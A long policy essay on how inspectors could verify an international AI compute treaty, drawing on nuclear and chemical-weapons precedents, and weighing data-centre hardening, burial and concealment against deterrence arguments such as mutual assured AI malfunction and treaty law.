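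Uranium enrichment plants are difficult to open to inspectors because the design of their centrifuges is commercially valuable and would help anyone trying to build a bomb. In the early 1980s Britain and five other countries agreed with the IAEA and its European counterpart, Euratom, on how inspectors would enter the halls where the centrifuges run. Inspectors can arrive unannounced a limited number of times a year and follow agreed routes. They look for changes to the pipework that would allow the plant to make weapons-grade uranium, but do not study the centrifuges themselves. Armed police guard one such plant, at Capenhurst in Cheshire.

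Managed access does not prevent every dispute. In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende plant, which it had put behind screens. After months of negotiation, the two sides agreed that the centrifuges would stay covered but inspectors could see the connected pipes and valves. Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol, so it reached this compromise under an ordinary safeguards agreement.

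The United States has much greater freedom to refuse. Its version of the protocol, in force since 2009, has an exclusion for activities of direct national security significance and the places and information associated with them. Where the exclusion applies, the United States does not have to offer the agency another way to get its answer.

This exclusion did little damage to nuclear safeguards, because the United States openly has nuclear weapons and nobody expects the IAEA to show otherwise. An AI agreement would exist largely to check the United States and China. If it contained the same exclusion, either country could close a data centre to inspectors by giving it some defence work. Article 7 is the better model, since it lets a country protect its secrets but still requires it to answer the inspectors' questions.

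### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out in more detail what a host may hide. During a challenge inspection, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to the listed chemicals and their breakdown products. It can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings at random to inspect. The host must make every reasonable effort to show that any object or building to which it limits access is unrelated to the suspected violation.

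Covers and random selection would work well at a data centre, but logging off the computers would leave nothing running for inspectors who came to check a workload.

No party appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so these rules are largely untested outside exercises. They still deserve to be taken seriously, partly because a request is hard to block. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes against it within 12 hours. Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, an inspection would need the Council's approval to start, so it would be considerably easier to block.

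Routine treaty inspections of chemical companies provide much more experience. In the United States, many of the plants were for years also subject to the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which covered about 3,200 high-risk facilities by 2023. Some chemicals brought a plant under both the treaty and the standards, because terrorists could also use the weapon precursors that treaty inspectors look for. The standards required a security plan, restricted who could read it, and required background checks on people with unescorted access to sensitive areas.

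The two regimes could coexist because they covered different information. Treaty inspectors examined production equipment and records to find out what the plant made. They did not need the security plan, and an official host team accompanied them, so they did not need unescorted access either. There seems to be no public record of the anti-terrorism rules preventing a treaty inspection. Congress let the anti-terrorism programme lapse in July 2023 for reasons unrelated to the convention.

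Most of this could apply to an AI data centre. Inspectors could be escorted through a list of halls without access to the security plan. This would protect the building fairly well, but it would not protect a model that inspectors had to look inside.

### Why a workload is harder to inspect than uranium

Inspectors can measure uranium without opening its container. They weigh the cylinder and use a detector to pick up gamma rays characteristic of uranium-235, the form of uranium needed for weapons. They can estimate from these readings how much uranium-235 the cylinder holds, without learning anything that would help a rival build a better centrifuge. Counting chips is similar, because inspectors can learn little from a chip's serial number about the model running on it.

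Training a new model and answering the public's questions both consist of vast numbers of multiplications on the same chips. They differ in their software and data, which the company most wants to keep secret. A chip can switch from one task to the other within minutes without leaving a physical trace, whereas particles of enriched uranium cling to surfaces for years.

A nuclear warhead is a closer comparison than a cylinder of uranium. An inspector could confirm that a warhead is genuine by measuring its gamma rays, but a detailed reading would also reveal secrets of its design. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on this problem between 1996 and 2002, and British and Norwegian teams later built prototypes of a device called an information barrier. It takes the detailed reading inside a sealed box and shows the inspector only a red or green light. The host has to trust that the box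 does not leak the reading, and the inspector has to trust that it does not always show green. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier.

Nuclear inspections therefore offer a strong precedent for visits, counts and cameras, but a much weaker one for checking workloads. Decades of work on information barriers have produced a promising method that governments have not yet relied on in an agreement.

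Alternatively, national officials could read the code. Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment in August that would give the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, the power to inspect certain frontier AI systems. British officials could then learn what was running at Blyth without showing the code to foreign inspectors. Other parties to the treaty would still have to trust the institute's findings, though, and treaty inspectors are meant to remove the need for that trust.

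### Technical ways to protect the code

Scher and Thiergart discuss several ways to check a workload without giving inspectors free access to the code or weights. One, which Baker and colleagues also propose, is to re-run part of the workload in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. The data centre could stand inside the fence at Blyth, and only the result of each comparison would leave it. The IAEA and the Japanese authorities already share a laboratory for analysing samples at the Rokkasho nuclear reprocessing plant in Japan. Baker and colleagues say that building such trusted clusters is among the tasks that remain.

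Another method is to infer the type of work a data centre is doing from its power consumption. Scher and Thiergart think this would be difficult if a government were determined to deceive inspectors, but that temporary access to the code might make it feasible. The company would run known examples of training and ordinary use while inspectors recorded the power each consumed. Inspectors could then use the recordings to interpret later readings, so the company would have to expose its code only once, preferably under supervision.

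They are more optimistic about limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to everything else. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but would not need access to the code.

Rough figures show why this could work. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second (tokens are the fragments of words that language models generate) and each token takes four bytes, the group needs to send about half a megabyte a second. To train a model jointly with other groups, it would have to exchange updates to the weights thousands of times. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a full update is 200 gigabytes and would take about four and a half days to send at that speed.

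Companies could compress the updates or exchange them less often, and Scher and Thiergart warn that progress in distributed training makes verification harder. The limit also would not stop a group from training on its own. At half their peak speed, 128 H100s would take about six months to reach 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. They would reach 10^22, the point at which the draft would start to require approval, in less than two days.

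The same slow connection would help protect the site. A thief who broke into the group's computers would need more than three weeks to send out a terabyte of weights at half a megabyte a second, which would give the operator time to notice. Treaty inspectors and a national security agency would both want at least this measure.

A more ambitious proposal puts a secure processor beside each AI chip to compare the chip's memory with the work the company has declared. An enclosure around both would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. This would worry an operator with a duty to keep its service running, because a false alarm or a clumsy repair could destroy working equipment.

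In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version of the enclosure in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Eight months later, Baker and colleagues still considered it an unsolved problem.

Some checks could also be made without a visit. A chip could prove to the other party roughly where it is by replying to servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within five milliseconds is at most 500 kilometres from the server, since the signal has to travel both ways. But each chip would need a secret digital key to identify itself, and anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in its place.

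Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they examined need years of research. Until that work is done, governments could start with counts and cameras, but to verify workloads they would have to either read some code or accept a good deal of doubt.

### Foreign reviews of data centres under existing law

American officials have already claimed a right to visit data centres abroad. In autumn 2024 the US Commerce Department extended its validated end-user programme to data centres, which let approved foreign companies import advanced AI chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants had to describe their security and customers and accept on-site reviews by American officials. British buyers did not generally need such licences, so American officials would not have reviewed the Blyth site under this programme.

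In January 2025 the Biden administration built a worldwide licensing system around the programme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that system, and in November 2026 it tightened its chip rules again. It is uncertain how much the department still relies on these reviews.

The programme suggests that companies will admit foreign officials if the reward is large enough. But it is a limited precedent for a treaty because the visits go in only one direction. A data centre in the Gulf that wants American chips has a reason to let American officials in, but the programme offers American data centres nothing for admitting foreign officials. A Chinese government that accepted inspections at home would expect its own experts to see sites in Texas.

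Under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive, the European Commission can organise an advisory mission to a critical entity that provides essential services in at least six member states. The team includes experts from the host country and from the countries that depend on the service, and the host country must give it access to the relevant information, systems and facilities. Another member state or the Commission can propose a mission, but the host country must agree to it. The mission assesses how well the entity protects itself, so its purpose is much closer to critical-infrastructure policy than to arms control.

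Data centres are outside this arrangement because Article 8 of the directive excludes banking, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure from several chapters, including the one on advisory missions. Data centres are instead covered by NIS2, under which their own national authority can inspect them and experts from other member states can join voluntary reviews of that authority's work. A company that runs a power grid across six countries may therefore receive a team of foreign experts under the directive, unlike one that runs data centres there.

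## Hardening, burying and dispersing data centres

Blast walls do not make chips harder to count for an inspector who is allowed inside the building. How an operator builds a site matters much more to a government that relies on satellites, or that wants to be able to disable a rival's data centre. Operators have had stronger reasons to build defensively since March 2026, when drones put Amazon data centres in the Gulf out of action.

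### Four kinds of protection

Officials and engineers use "resilience" loosely, and it can mean any of four aims that affect a treaty differently. In the narrow sense, resilience is a service's ability to continue or recover after a failure, accident or attack. Hardening makes a building more difficult to damage or enter. Dispersal spreads equipment over several sites, so that losing one does not mean losing everything. Concealment keeps others from learning that a site exists, where it is or what it does.

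The table applies these aims to five measures that an operator might consider for the Blyth campus.

| Measure | Survival of accidents | Survival of attack | Visibility to satellites | Others' ability to stop the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup generator (resilience) | Better, especially in power cuts | Better if the attacker hits only the grid | Unchanged | Cutting the grid connection is no longer enough |
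| Blast wall (hardening) | Little change | Better against car bombs and near misses | Unchanged | Slightly reduced for force, unchanged for hacking |
| Roof over the cooling plant (hardening and concealment) | Possibly worse, if it restricts airflow | Better against small drones | Hides the number of cooling units, but not all the heat | Slightly reduced for force |
| Data hall in a mine (hardening and some concealment) | Better in storms, worse in a fire | Much better for the chips; power and cooling stay exposed | Hides the hall, but not power lines or heat | Much reduced for force, unchanged for hacking |
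| One campus split into ten (dispersal) | Small losses more likely, total loss much less | Better, since the attacker needs more hits | More sites to find, each less conspicuous | Reduced, since others must act at up to ten sites |

A steel mesh over the cooling plant would stop many of the small drones that a roof would, but it would obstruct the airflow less and leave the fans visible to satellites.

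Dispersing capacity across several sites makes a partial loss more likely but a total loss much less likely. Suppose a serious fire or flood closes any given site in 2% of years, and accidents at different sites are independent. A single campus then has a 2% chance each year of losing everything. With ten smaller sites, there is an 18% chance that at least one closes (1 − 0.98^10), but each closure removes only a tenth of the capacity, and the chance of losing all ten is negligible. An attacker able to hit three sites could destroy the single campus, or 30% of the dispersed capacity. After a closure, a hospital's records system can move to the surviving sites. Dispersal protects a particular training run less well, because a run that spans all ten sites may have to stop until engineers reconfigure it.

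Backup generators could do more than a blast wall to keep a forbidden training run going, even though they look harmless. A site the size of Blyth could reach the training limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about three hours. If its generators could carry the full load for a day, a rival could not stop that run by cutting the grid connection. A run a hundred times larger would take about twelve days, and few sites store enough fuel for that.

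### The strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against targets around the Gulf. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, first said that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at a site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). On 2 March it blamed drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE, and one had landed close enough to a third site, in Bahrain, to damage it.

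AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, further damage from the water used to put out fires. Fortune (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited compared with earlier software faults that had caused outages worldwide. However, nearly 60 AWS services went down, as did banking apps and financial technology platforms that depended on them, according to TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities*.

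Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected from the start that recovery would be prolonged because of the physical damage. On 24 March the company confirmed that service in Bahrain had been disrupted again after more drone attacks, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

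More than six months after the first strikes, one AWS site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and the company had given no timeline for recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reported that AWS had restored five services at each site, while more than 130 remained disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain.

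For customers, the most useful protection was a copy of their data somewhere else. AWS told them to move to other regions. The UAE generally has strict rules on where domestic companies keep data, meant to keep it under national control. These rules hindered dispersal, so the government let some organisations move their data abroad while AWS made repairs.

UAE officials have also suggested building data centres underground and placing drone defences near them, Hindustan Times reported. Companies have reacted in different ways. Amazon and Microsoft said in August they would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year, and Microsoft was continuing to build a 200 MW site in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI had not signed a lease at the UAE's planned 5 GW complex, where it was to be the first tenant.

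The sites Iran hit were cloud data centres. AI data centres tend to be much larger, which makes them easier targets. They cost an estimated $50 billion or more per gigawatt, so a 500 MW site would cost at least $25 billion, mostly for equipment, which operators cannot back up as they can data. Iran said it attacked the Bahrain site to identify how such centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work, and its Revolutionary Guards later threatened Microsoft, Oracle, Alphabet and Nvidia.

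Jack Alexander, an analyst at the security firm Quorum Cyber, told TechTarget that countries need to treat data centres as critical national infrastructure and protect them accordingly. Britain had already given its data centres that status, but the status does not come with air defence.

### What burial costs and why companies choose it

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports that few companies have moved underground. Most rely on fences, vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. A security consultant to these companies said that protection against missiles had not been the top priority.

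Larry Hall, who sells bunker property in Kansas, told Jones that a new nuclear-hardened bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice as much as building above ground. At that price, a 100,000-square-foot shelter would cost about $200 million before power, cooling and servers. If it held 50 MW of computing at $50 billion per gigawatt, the whole data centre would cost about $2.5 billion, and going underground would add $100 million, or 4%. This estimate excludes the extra cost of underground cooling.

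Delay may be the greater expense. Hall estimates that an underground site takes more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. A company that opens a year later than its rivals loses a year's use of the site and may lose customers. Converting an existing space can be cheaper. The least expensive project Hall's firm has priced was an existing 54,000-square-foot bunker at $45 million, or about $830 per square foot.

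Lefdal Mine Datacenter, on the west coast of Norway, opened in a former olivine mine in 2017. It uses cold fjord water for cooling and buys hydroelectric power. The company advertises the cheap cooling and renewable electricity as well as the security the rock provides, so running costs were at least part of the reason for choosing a mine.

In 2008, the internet company Bahnhof opened its Pionen data centre in a Cold War civil-defence shelter in Stockholm, under about 30 metres of granite. It advertised the shelter's protection and published photographs of the interior, which has plants and waterfalls. A data centre can therefore be underground without being secret.

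### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument for leaving data centres vulnerable comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals respond with "preventive sabotage". The sabotage might start with covert interference in a training run and, as a last resort, extend to strikes on data centres.

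Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building large data centres in remote places, so that an attack would not endanger a city. The Blyth campus is beside a town and would not meet that standard. Scher and colleagues decided against including such a rule in their draft treaty. Hendrycks and his co-authors also argue that the threat of attack gives states leverage to demand inspections from their rivals, so that no state has to rely on spying alone.

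They do not propose a ban on blast walls, bunkers or burial. Their closest statement on hardening is in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post presenting their argument, which puts "terrorist-proof security" ahead of "superpower-proof security". It describes security against the most capable states as daunting and arguably much less crucial than security against insiders and non-state attackers. This sets a priority for spending but does not forbid stronger security.

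An argument for a ban on hardening therefore has to extend theirs:

1. A state with a decisive lead in AI could threaten its rivals' survival.
2. Rivals that saw such a project coming would sabotage it.
3. Because states expect sabotage, they refrain from starting such projects.
4. This works only as long as rivals can see the projects and stop them.
5. Hardening, burial and concealment reduce their ability to do so.
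6. States should therefore agree not to protect AI data centres in these ways.

The first three premises are the core of MAIM. The fourth appears in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which concludes that a regime based on threats of sabotage would be stable only if each side had enough visibility and enough capacity for sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not draw the conclusion inferred here from these premises.

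#### Whether the threat would work

Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, disputes the first premise. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that very capable AI will arrive through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to appear. No state would then gain absolute dominance at a single moment, and a rival would have no obvious reason to attack on one day instead of another.

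Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had already criticised the threat itself in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). As Mazarr summarises their reply, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and their intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could also prevent the attack, so racing might look safer than restraint. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side scrutinised the other for signs of a breakthrough.

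The Gulf strikes showed that a few hits can put a data centre out of service for months, which supports the view that such buildings are fragile. But they are only partly relevant here, because Iran was already at war, fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE and had targets within 200 miles. An American attack on data centres in inland China would be very different. The RAND objection would be weaker if only a handful of campuses could train the most advanced models, because an attacker would need to hit only those, but dispersing the data centres would strengthen it again.

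Other critics focus on what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line and MAIM does not. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, argues that successful deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to respond, and that MAIM in its current form does not meet the conditions for stability. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state might miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake ordinary activity for one and attack without cause. Banning bunkers would solve neither problem, since a new training method can be just as hard to detect in an unhardened building.

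In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja responded to Hendrycks's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and the task is to find measures that make the situation more stable.

Governments may well try to sabotage each other's data centres, but that is not a reason to leave the sites exposed. A government that expects sabotage has reason to protect its sites. If vulnerability benefits everyone only when both sides accept it, each side still has an incentive to bury its data centres, and an informal understanding is unlikely to hold. Supporters of restraint would need an agreement that the parties could verify.

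#### Which kind of hardening matters

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes sabotage that escalates from cyber attacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Blast walls and burial protect only against the most destructive of these attacks. Data centres also need cyber security, because a state could use the milder forms of sabotage to interfere with a project without killing anyone.

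*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if frontier AI projects became very resistant to cyber attacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. On this reasoning, the most destabilising protection is a well-defended network, which the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its foreign counterparts require. A treaty that kept mild sabotage possible would have to let operators leave weaknesses in their systems. Criminals would find these weaknesses too, and no government could sensibly accept that for a data centre that also held hospital records.

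A rule could try to distinguish between attackers, as *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* does, by asking operators to keep out criminals and terrorists but not a superpower's intelligence service. It would be nearly impossible to enforce, because a security team that finds an intruder cannot wait to learn who sent them before blocking their access.

#### The opposite view of stability

Other RAND researchers think states should protect their AI systems more. Drawing on nuclear history, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend making the American AI industry more resilient to deter conflict in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In *AGI Rideout* (2026), a RAND podcast about the paper, Mueller recalls that both superpowers feared surprise attack in the 1950s. By the late 1960s, each had missiles that could survive a first strike, so neither had to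 act at once in a crisis, and crises became less intense.

Mazarr reaches a similar conclusion and is more specific about the means. He says the United States should hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, defend it against physical and cyber attack, and harden likely targets. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other.

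The nuclear comparison is less clear than Mazarr suggests. A missile that can survive an attack lets its owner wait, but a data centre that can survive one lets its owner continue the project that worries the rival. That makes it more like the missile defences restricted by the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which might have made a protected country feel free to attack. Both comparisons depend on how quickly AI advantages arrive. If they come slowly, as Mazarr expects, a protected data centre threatens nobody in particular and gives its owner less reason to panic. If they could come within weeks, a rival that saw the owner building a bunker might conclude that it had to act before the bunker was finished.

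Two of Mazarr's aims are also in tension. He wants Washington to hide parts of its AI infrastructure and to know as much as possible about China's programmes, but American intelligence would know less if Beijing hid parts of its own. Hardening and dispersal have less of this drawback, so a government could adopt most of his strategy without the concealment.

### Whether a power to disable chips needs exposed sites

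Another argument for keeping data centres reachable does not depend on MAIM. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, other parties could disable a persistent violator's chips, which might suggest that the chips should be within their reach.

How exposed a data centre must be depends on who would disable it. If the host government cooperates, an official can enter and switch off the power, even if the site is underground. If the parties have installed a device that can switch off chips remotely, it will work underground as long as it has a working connection. The building needs to be vulnerable to outside attack only if the data centre must be disabled by force against the government's will. Even then, outsiders could attack the substation or cooling plant instead, because operators cannot bury everything a large data centre needs.

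Forbidding protection for that last case would leave the sites open to attack by anyone with a drone, including states outside the treaty and groups that no treaty binds. It would also leave compliant parties' data centres as exposed as a violator's. Negotiators could get much of the same deterrent effect by relying on the draft's requirement to keep chips in a few declared places, or by delaying shipments of replacement chips to a state under investigation.

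That consolidation requirement is harder to reconcile with infrastructure protection than any of the draft's provisions on walls. A resilience adviser would tell a country with most of its AI chips on one campus to spread them out, but under the draft, the treaty body could ask the country to use fewer sites. Ten declared sites with inspectors at each might satisfy both, but would cost the treaty body more.

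### Whether any law requires hardening

None of the main data centre regimes, whether in force or before a parliament, appears to require burial or bomb-resistant walls. They mostly require operators to manage risks and keep the service running, and let operators decide how. The British bill requires only proportionate measures. The European Commission's 2024 implementing regulation under NIS2 is more detailed. It requires data centre providers to reduce the effects of natural disasters and other physical threats, intentional or not, but does not require bunkers.

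Some building laws require blast protection to protect people. Finland, for example, requires civil-defence shelters in many large new buildings. Under such a law, a data centre might have to build a shelter for its staff but could still keep its servers in an ordinary hall.

A duty to manage risk can require more of operators when the risk increases. In Ukraine, the authorities have surrounded substations with rock-filled cages and built concrete shelters over some large transformers, because Russian drones and missiles kept hitting them. If Britain faced a comparable threat, Ofcom could reasonably ask operators what they had done about drones, and ministers could set physical security requirements under the Bill. It would be difficult to argue that a bunker was proportionate for a data centre in Northumberland in peacetime.

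Operators also usually have alternatives to burial. A hospital trust can keep its records in two cities, so the service survives the loss of one building. A company that trains models can save its work regularly and store the copies elsewhere. Operators can therefore nearly always meet the duty to maintain a service without burying anything, and a treaty that banned only burial would seldom conflict with that duty in Jenks's strict sense.

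If a treaty banned hardening and also required consolidation, an operator in a country under drone attack could neither strengthen its building nor spread its computers across several sites. Backup power would not help if the drones hit the data hall. The operator might then be unable to meet a duty to keep its services running, at least for services that have to run on AI chips within the country. Negotiators who want fewer sites should therefore let the parties protect the ones that remain.

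### Detecting underground construction

Burial would matter less to a treaty if other states could reliably detect it, and digging is conspicuous. The 100,000 square foot shelter described above covers about 9,300 square metres. With eight-metre ceilings, workers would have to remove about 74,000 cubic metres of rock, weighing some 200,000 tonnes. That is 10,000 lorry loads of 20 tonnes each, or 27 a day for a year, excluding rock from the access tunnels. The heap of removed rock shows up on satellite images.

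Iran's nuclear programme provides the best-known evidence. In 2002, commercial satellites photographed the underground halls at Natanz during construction, before workers covered them with earth. In September 2009, American, British and French leaders revealed a second enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, more than two years before it began enriching uranium. The discovery drew on intelligence sources as well as images.

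Intelligence agencies can find a tunnel without knowing what it is for. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a hillside at Kumchang-ri. After long negotiations, an American team visited in May 1999 and found an unfinished complex of mostly empty tunnels. An underground data centre would pose the same problem during construction, since a cavern for servers looks much like one for storage.

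Once the site is running, its heat is hard to hide, because nearly all the electricity it uses leaves as heat. A 50 MW underground hall with a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 would have to shed 65 MW. Evaporating water alone would take about 2,300 tonnes a day. The hall could instead be cooled with water from a river, or from a fjord as Lefdal is, but it would then discharge warm water. It would also need a power line and a substation, or its own generating plant.

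These signs are clearest for large new sites. Converting an existing mine takes little digging, and its owner can bring in servers along the existing road. A site next to a steelworks or a power station could mix its heat with its neighbour's. A hall with a few hundred chips would use less power than a supermarket, and satellites would have little chance of finding it. With a few years of images, governments can be fairly confident of detecting a buried campus on the scale of Blyth, but not a converted cellar.

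### Permitting hardening but forbidding concealment

A treaty could let states protect their data centres as heavily as they liked and forbid them only from hiding what they were doing. The Interim Agreement of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile launchers, is a precedent. Like the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of the same year, it prohibited deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but it did not stop either side from strengthening its silos.

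The two powers soon found a case that was hard to classify. American crews put shelters over the Minuteman missile silos they were strengthening. The Soviet Union complained that the shelters blocked its satellites' view. The United States replied that they kept out the weather, and later made them smaller. The SALT II treaty, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never ratified, banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification, whatever their purpose.

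That test would suit the roof over the cooling plant. It would be enough to show that analysts could no longer count the fans, without proving that the operator at Blyth meant to deceive. The operator could keep the roof, without revealing its thickness, if it gave the treaty body another way to get the same information, such as a meter on the cooling system.

Buried data centres are harder to verify, because rock hides whatever is beneath it. The treaty would have to require notice before digging began and a visit before the servers went in, so that inspectors had a complete floor plan. The dispute over Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, shows why the timing matters. Iran argued that it had to report the plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency said Iran should have reported it as soon as it decided to build. An AI treaty that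 tied the reporting deadline to the arrival of the chips would let a state finish the cavern before declaring it. Existing mines would need a separate rule requiring the owner to give notice before installing a large power supply.

Supporters of MAIM would object that a state could declare a bunker, admit inspectors for five years and then expel them, with its chips better protected than before. The rule provides only early warning against this, and the amount of warning depends on how many chips the bunker holds. A campus as large as Blyth could finish a forbidden run long before other governments had agreed what to do. A similar campus above ground would give them no more time, but it would leave them more ways to respond.

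## Which obligation prevails in law

A government that turns treaty inspectors away from a data centre will probably cite a domestic law forbidding the visit. The other parties to the treaty can disregard that law, but the company that runs the site must obey it.

### Between states

A state can legally breach an agreement only if the agreement is a treaty, and the Manchester Compact that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants may not be one. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents the compact as an aim of Britain's G20 presidency, and G20 governments usually record such agreements in joint declarations, which have no legal force. A government that signed a declaration and then kept its data centres closed would break a political promise, but the declaration would create no legal obligation that conflicted with its infrastructure law.

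The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, sets the main rules for binding agreements between states. Britain and China are parties. The United States never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Article 26 requires a state to perform its treaties in good faith, and Article 27 bars it from using its internal law to justify a failure to perform. If a treaty required inspections at Blyth, Britain could not justify refusing one by citing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, even after it became an Act.

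Article 46 contains the one exception based on internal law. A state can argue that its consent to the treaty was invalid because its representatives broke a domestic rule about who may conclude treaties. The rule must be of fundamental importance, and the violation must have been obvious to any other state acting normally and in good faith. Nigeria made this argument in a border dispute with Cameroon, because its head of state had signed a declaration in 1975 without the approval that Nigeria said its constitution required. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected the argument in 2002, because heads of state normally have the power to bind their countries and other governments need not keep track of each other's constitutions.

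A statute that protects data centres does not concern who may conclude treaties, so a government could not invoke it under Article 46. The article would come closer to applying if a British government ratified an AI treaty without first laying it before Parliament for the 21 sitting days that the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 normally requires. But the Act lets ministers skip this step in exceptional cases, and a foreign government could hardly tell an exceptional case from an unlawful one.

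A state can also plead necessity, which depends on the facts rather than on domestic law. It must show that breaking the treaty was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. Hungary pleaded necessity after abandoning a joint dam project on the Danube, and the ICJ found in 1997 that the dangers it feared were too uncertain. A state that refused an inspection for fear of exposing something sensitive would also have a weak plea, since it could usually cover the equipment or change the inspector's route.

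### Inside the state

In Britain, ministers can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament. British courts do not enforce a treaty until Parliament has passed an Act to implement it, because otherwise ministers could legislate alone. In 1989 the House of Lords applied this rule to creditors of the International Tin Council, a treaty organisation that had run out of money, and held that they could not use the treaty to recover what they were owed from the council's member states.

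An inspector who arrived at Blyth under a treaty that no Act had implemented would have no legal right to enter. The operator could refuse entry without citing national security. It could also let the inspector in, provided no statute, order or contract forbade it.

The American constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but courts directly apply only some of them, known as self-executing treaties. *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows how courts treat the others. In 2004, the ICJ found that the United States had broken a treaty on consular relations by failing to tell 51 Mexicans facing execution that they could contact their consulate. It ordered American courts to review their cases. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the ICJ's judgment was not directly enforceable in American courts and that the president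 could not make it enforceable on his own. Texas executed José Medellín that August. The ICJ later found that the United States had breached an ICJ order to delay the execution.

An AI treaty could put an American data centre in the same position. The United States might owe inspectors entry, and the president might want to admit them, but a court might find no domestic law requiring the company to let them in. Even a self-executing treaty ranks only equally with a federal statute, so Congress could override it with a later statute that clearly conflicts with it.

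Judges avoid many of these conflicts by reading statutes as consistent with treaties. In 1987, Congress passed a law that appeared to require closing the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the United Nations in New York, contrary to the treaty under which the United States hosts the UN. A federal judge ruled the following year that Congress had not clearly shown that it intended to override the treaty, and the mission stayed open. British judges likewise read an ambiguous statute in the way that respects Britain's treaties, but they cannot do this when a statute clearly prohibits what a treaty requires.

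Agreements concluded by the EU bind its member states as well as its institutions. However, Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. France might rely on this to keep a data centre's details from the European Commission. Article 346 would not excuse France from its obligations under an AI treaty to China or Britain, neither of which is a party to the EU treaty.

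The EU's Court of Justice has also read the exception narrowly. In 2009 it ruled against several member states, including Finland, that had refused to pay customs duties on imported military equipment or to send the Commission the figures. It held that a state must show why it needs the exception, and noted that the customs system already had confidentiality rules that could protect security. Strict rules on handling secrets at a treaty body would likewise make a refusal harder to justify.

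### An inspection that a security direction forbids

Suppose Britain has ratified an AI treaty but not yet passed an Act to implement it. The treaty body asks to visit the data centre at Blyth and install a power meter. The Security Service suspects that one of the inspectors works for a foreign intelligence agency, so a minister orders the operator not to admit the team.

Part 4 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create a power to give such orders, separate from the August amendments on risky suppliers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) describes the power's original form. A minister could direct a regulated company to take or avoid an action if an actual or threatened compromise of its network and information systems posed a risk to national security. The direction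 would have to be necessary and proportionate. The risk would not have to threaten the continuity of the service, so a site that only trained AI models could also receive a direction.

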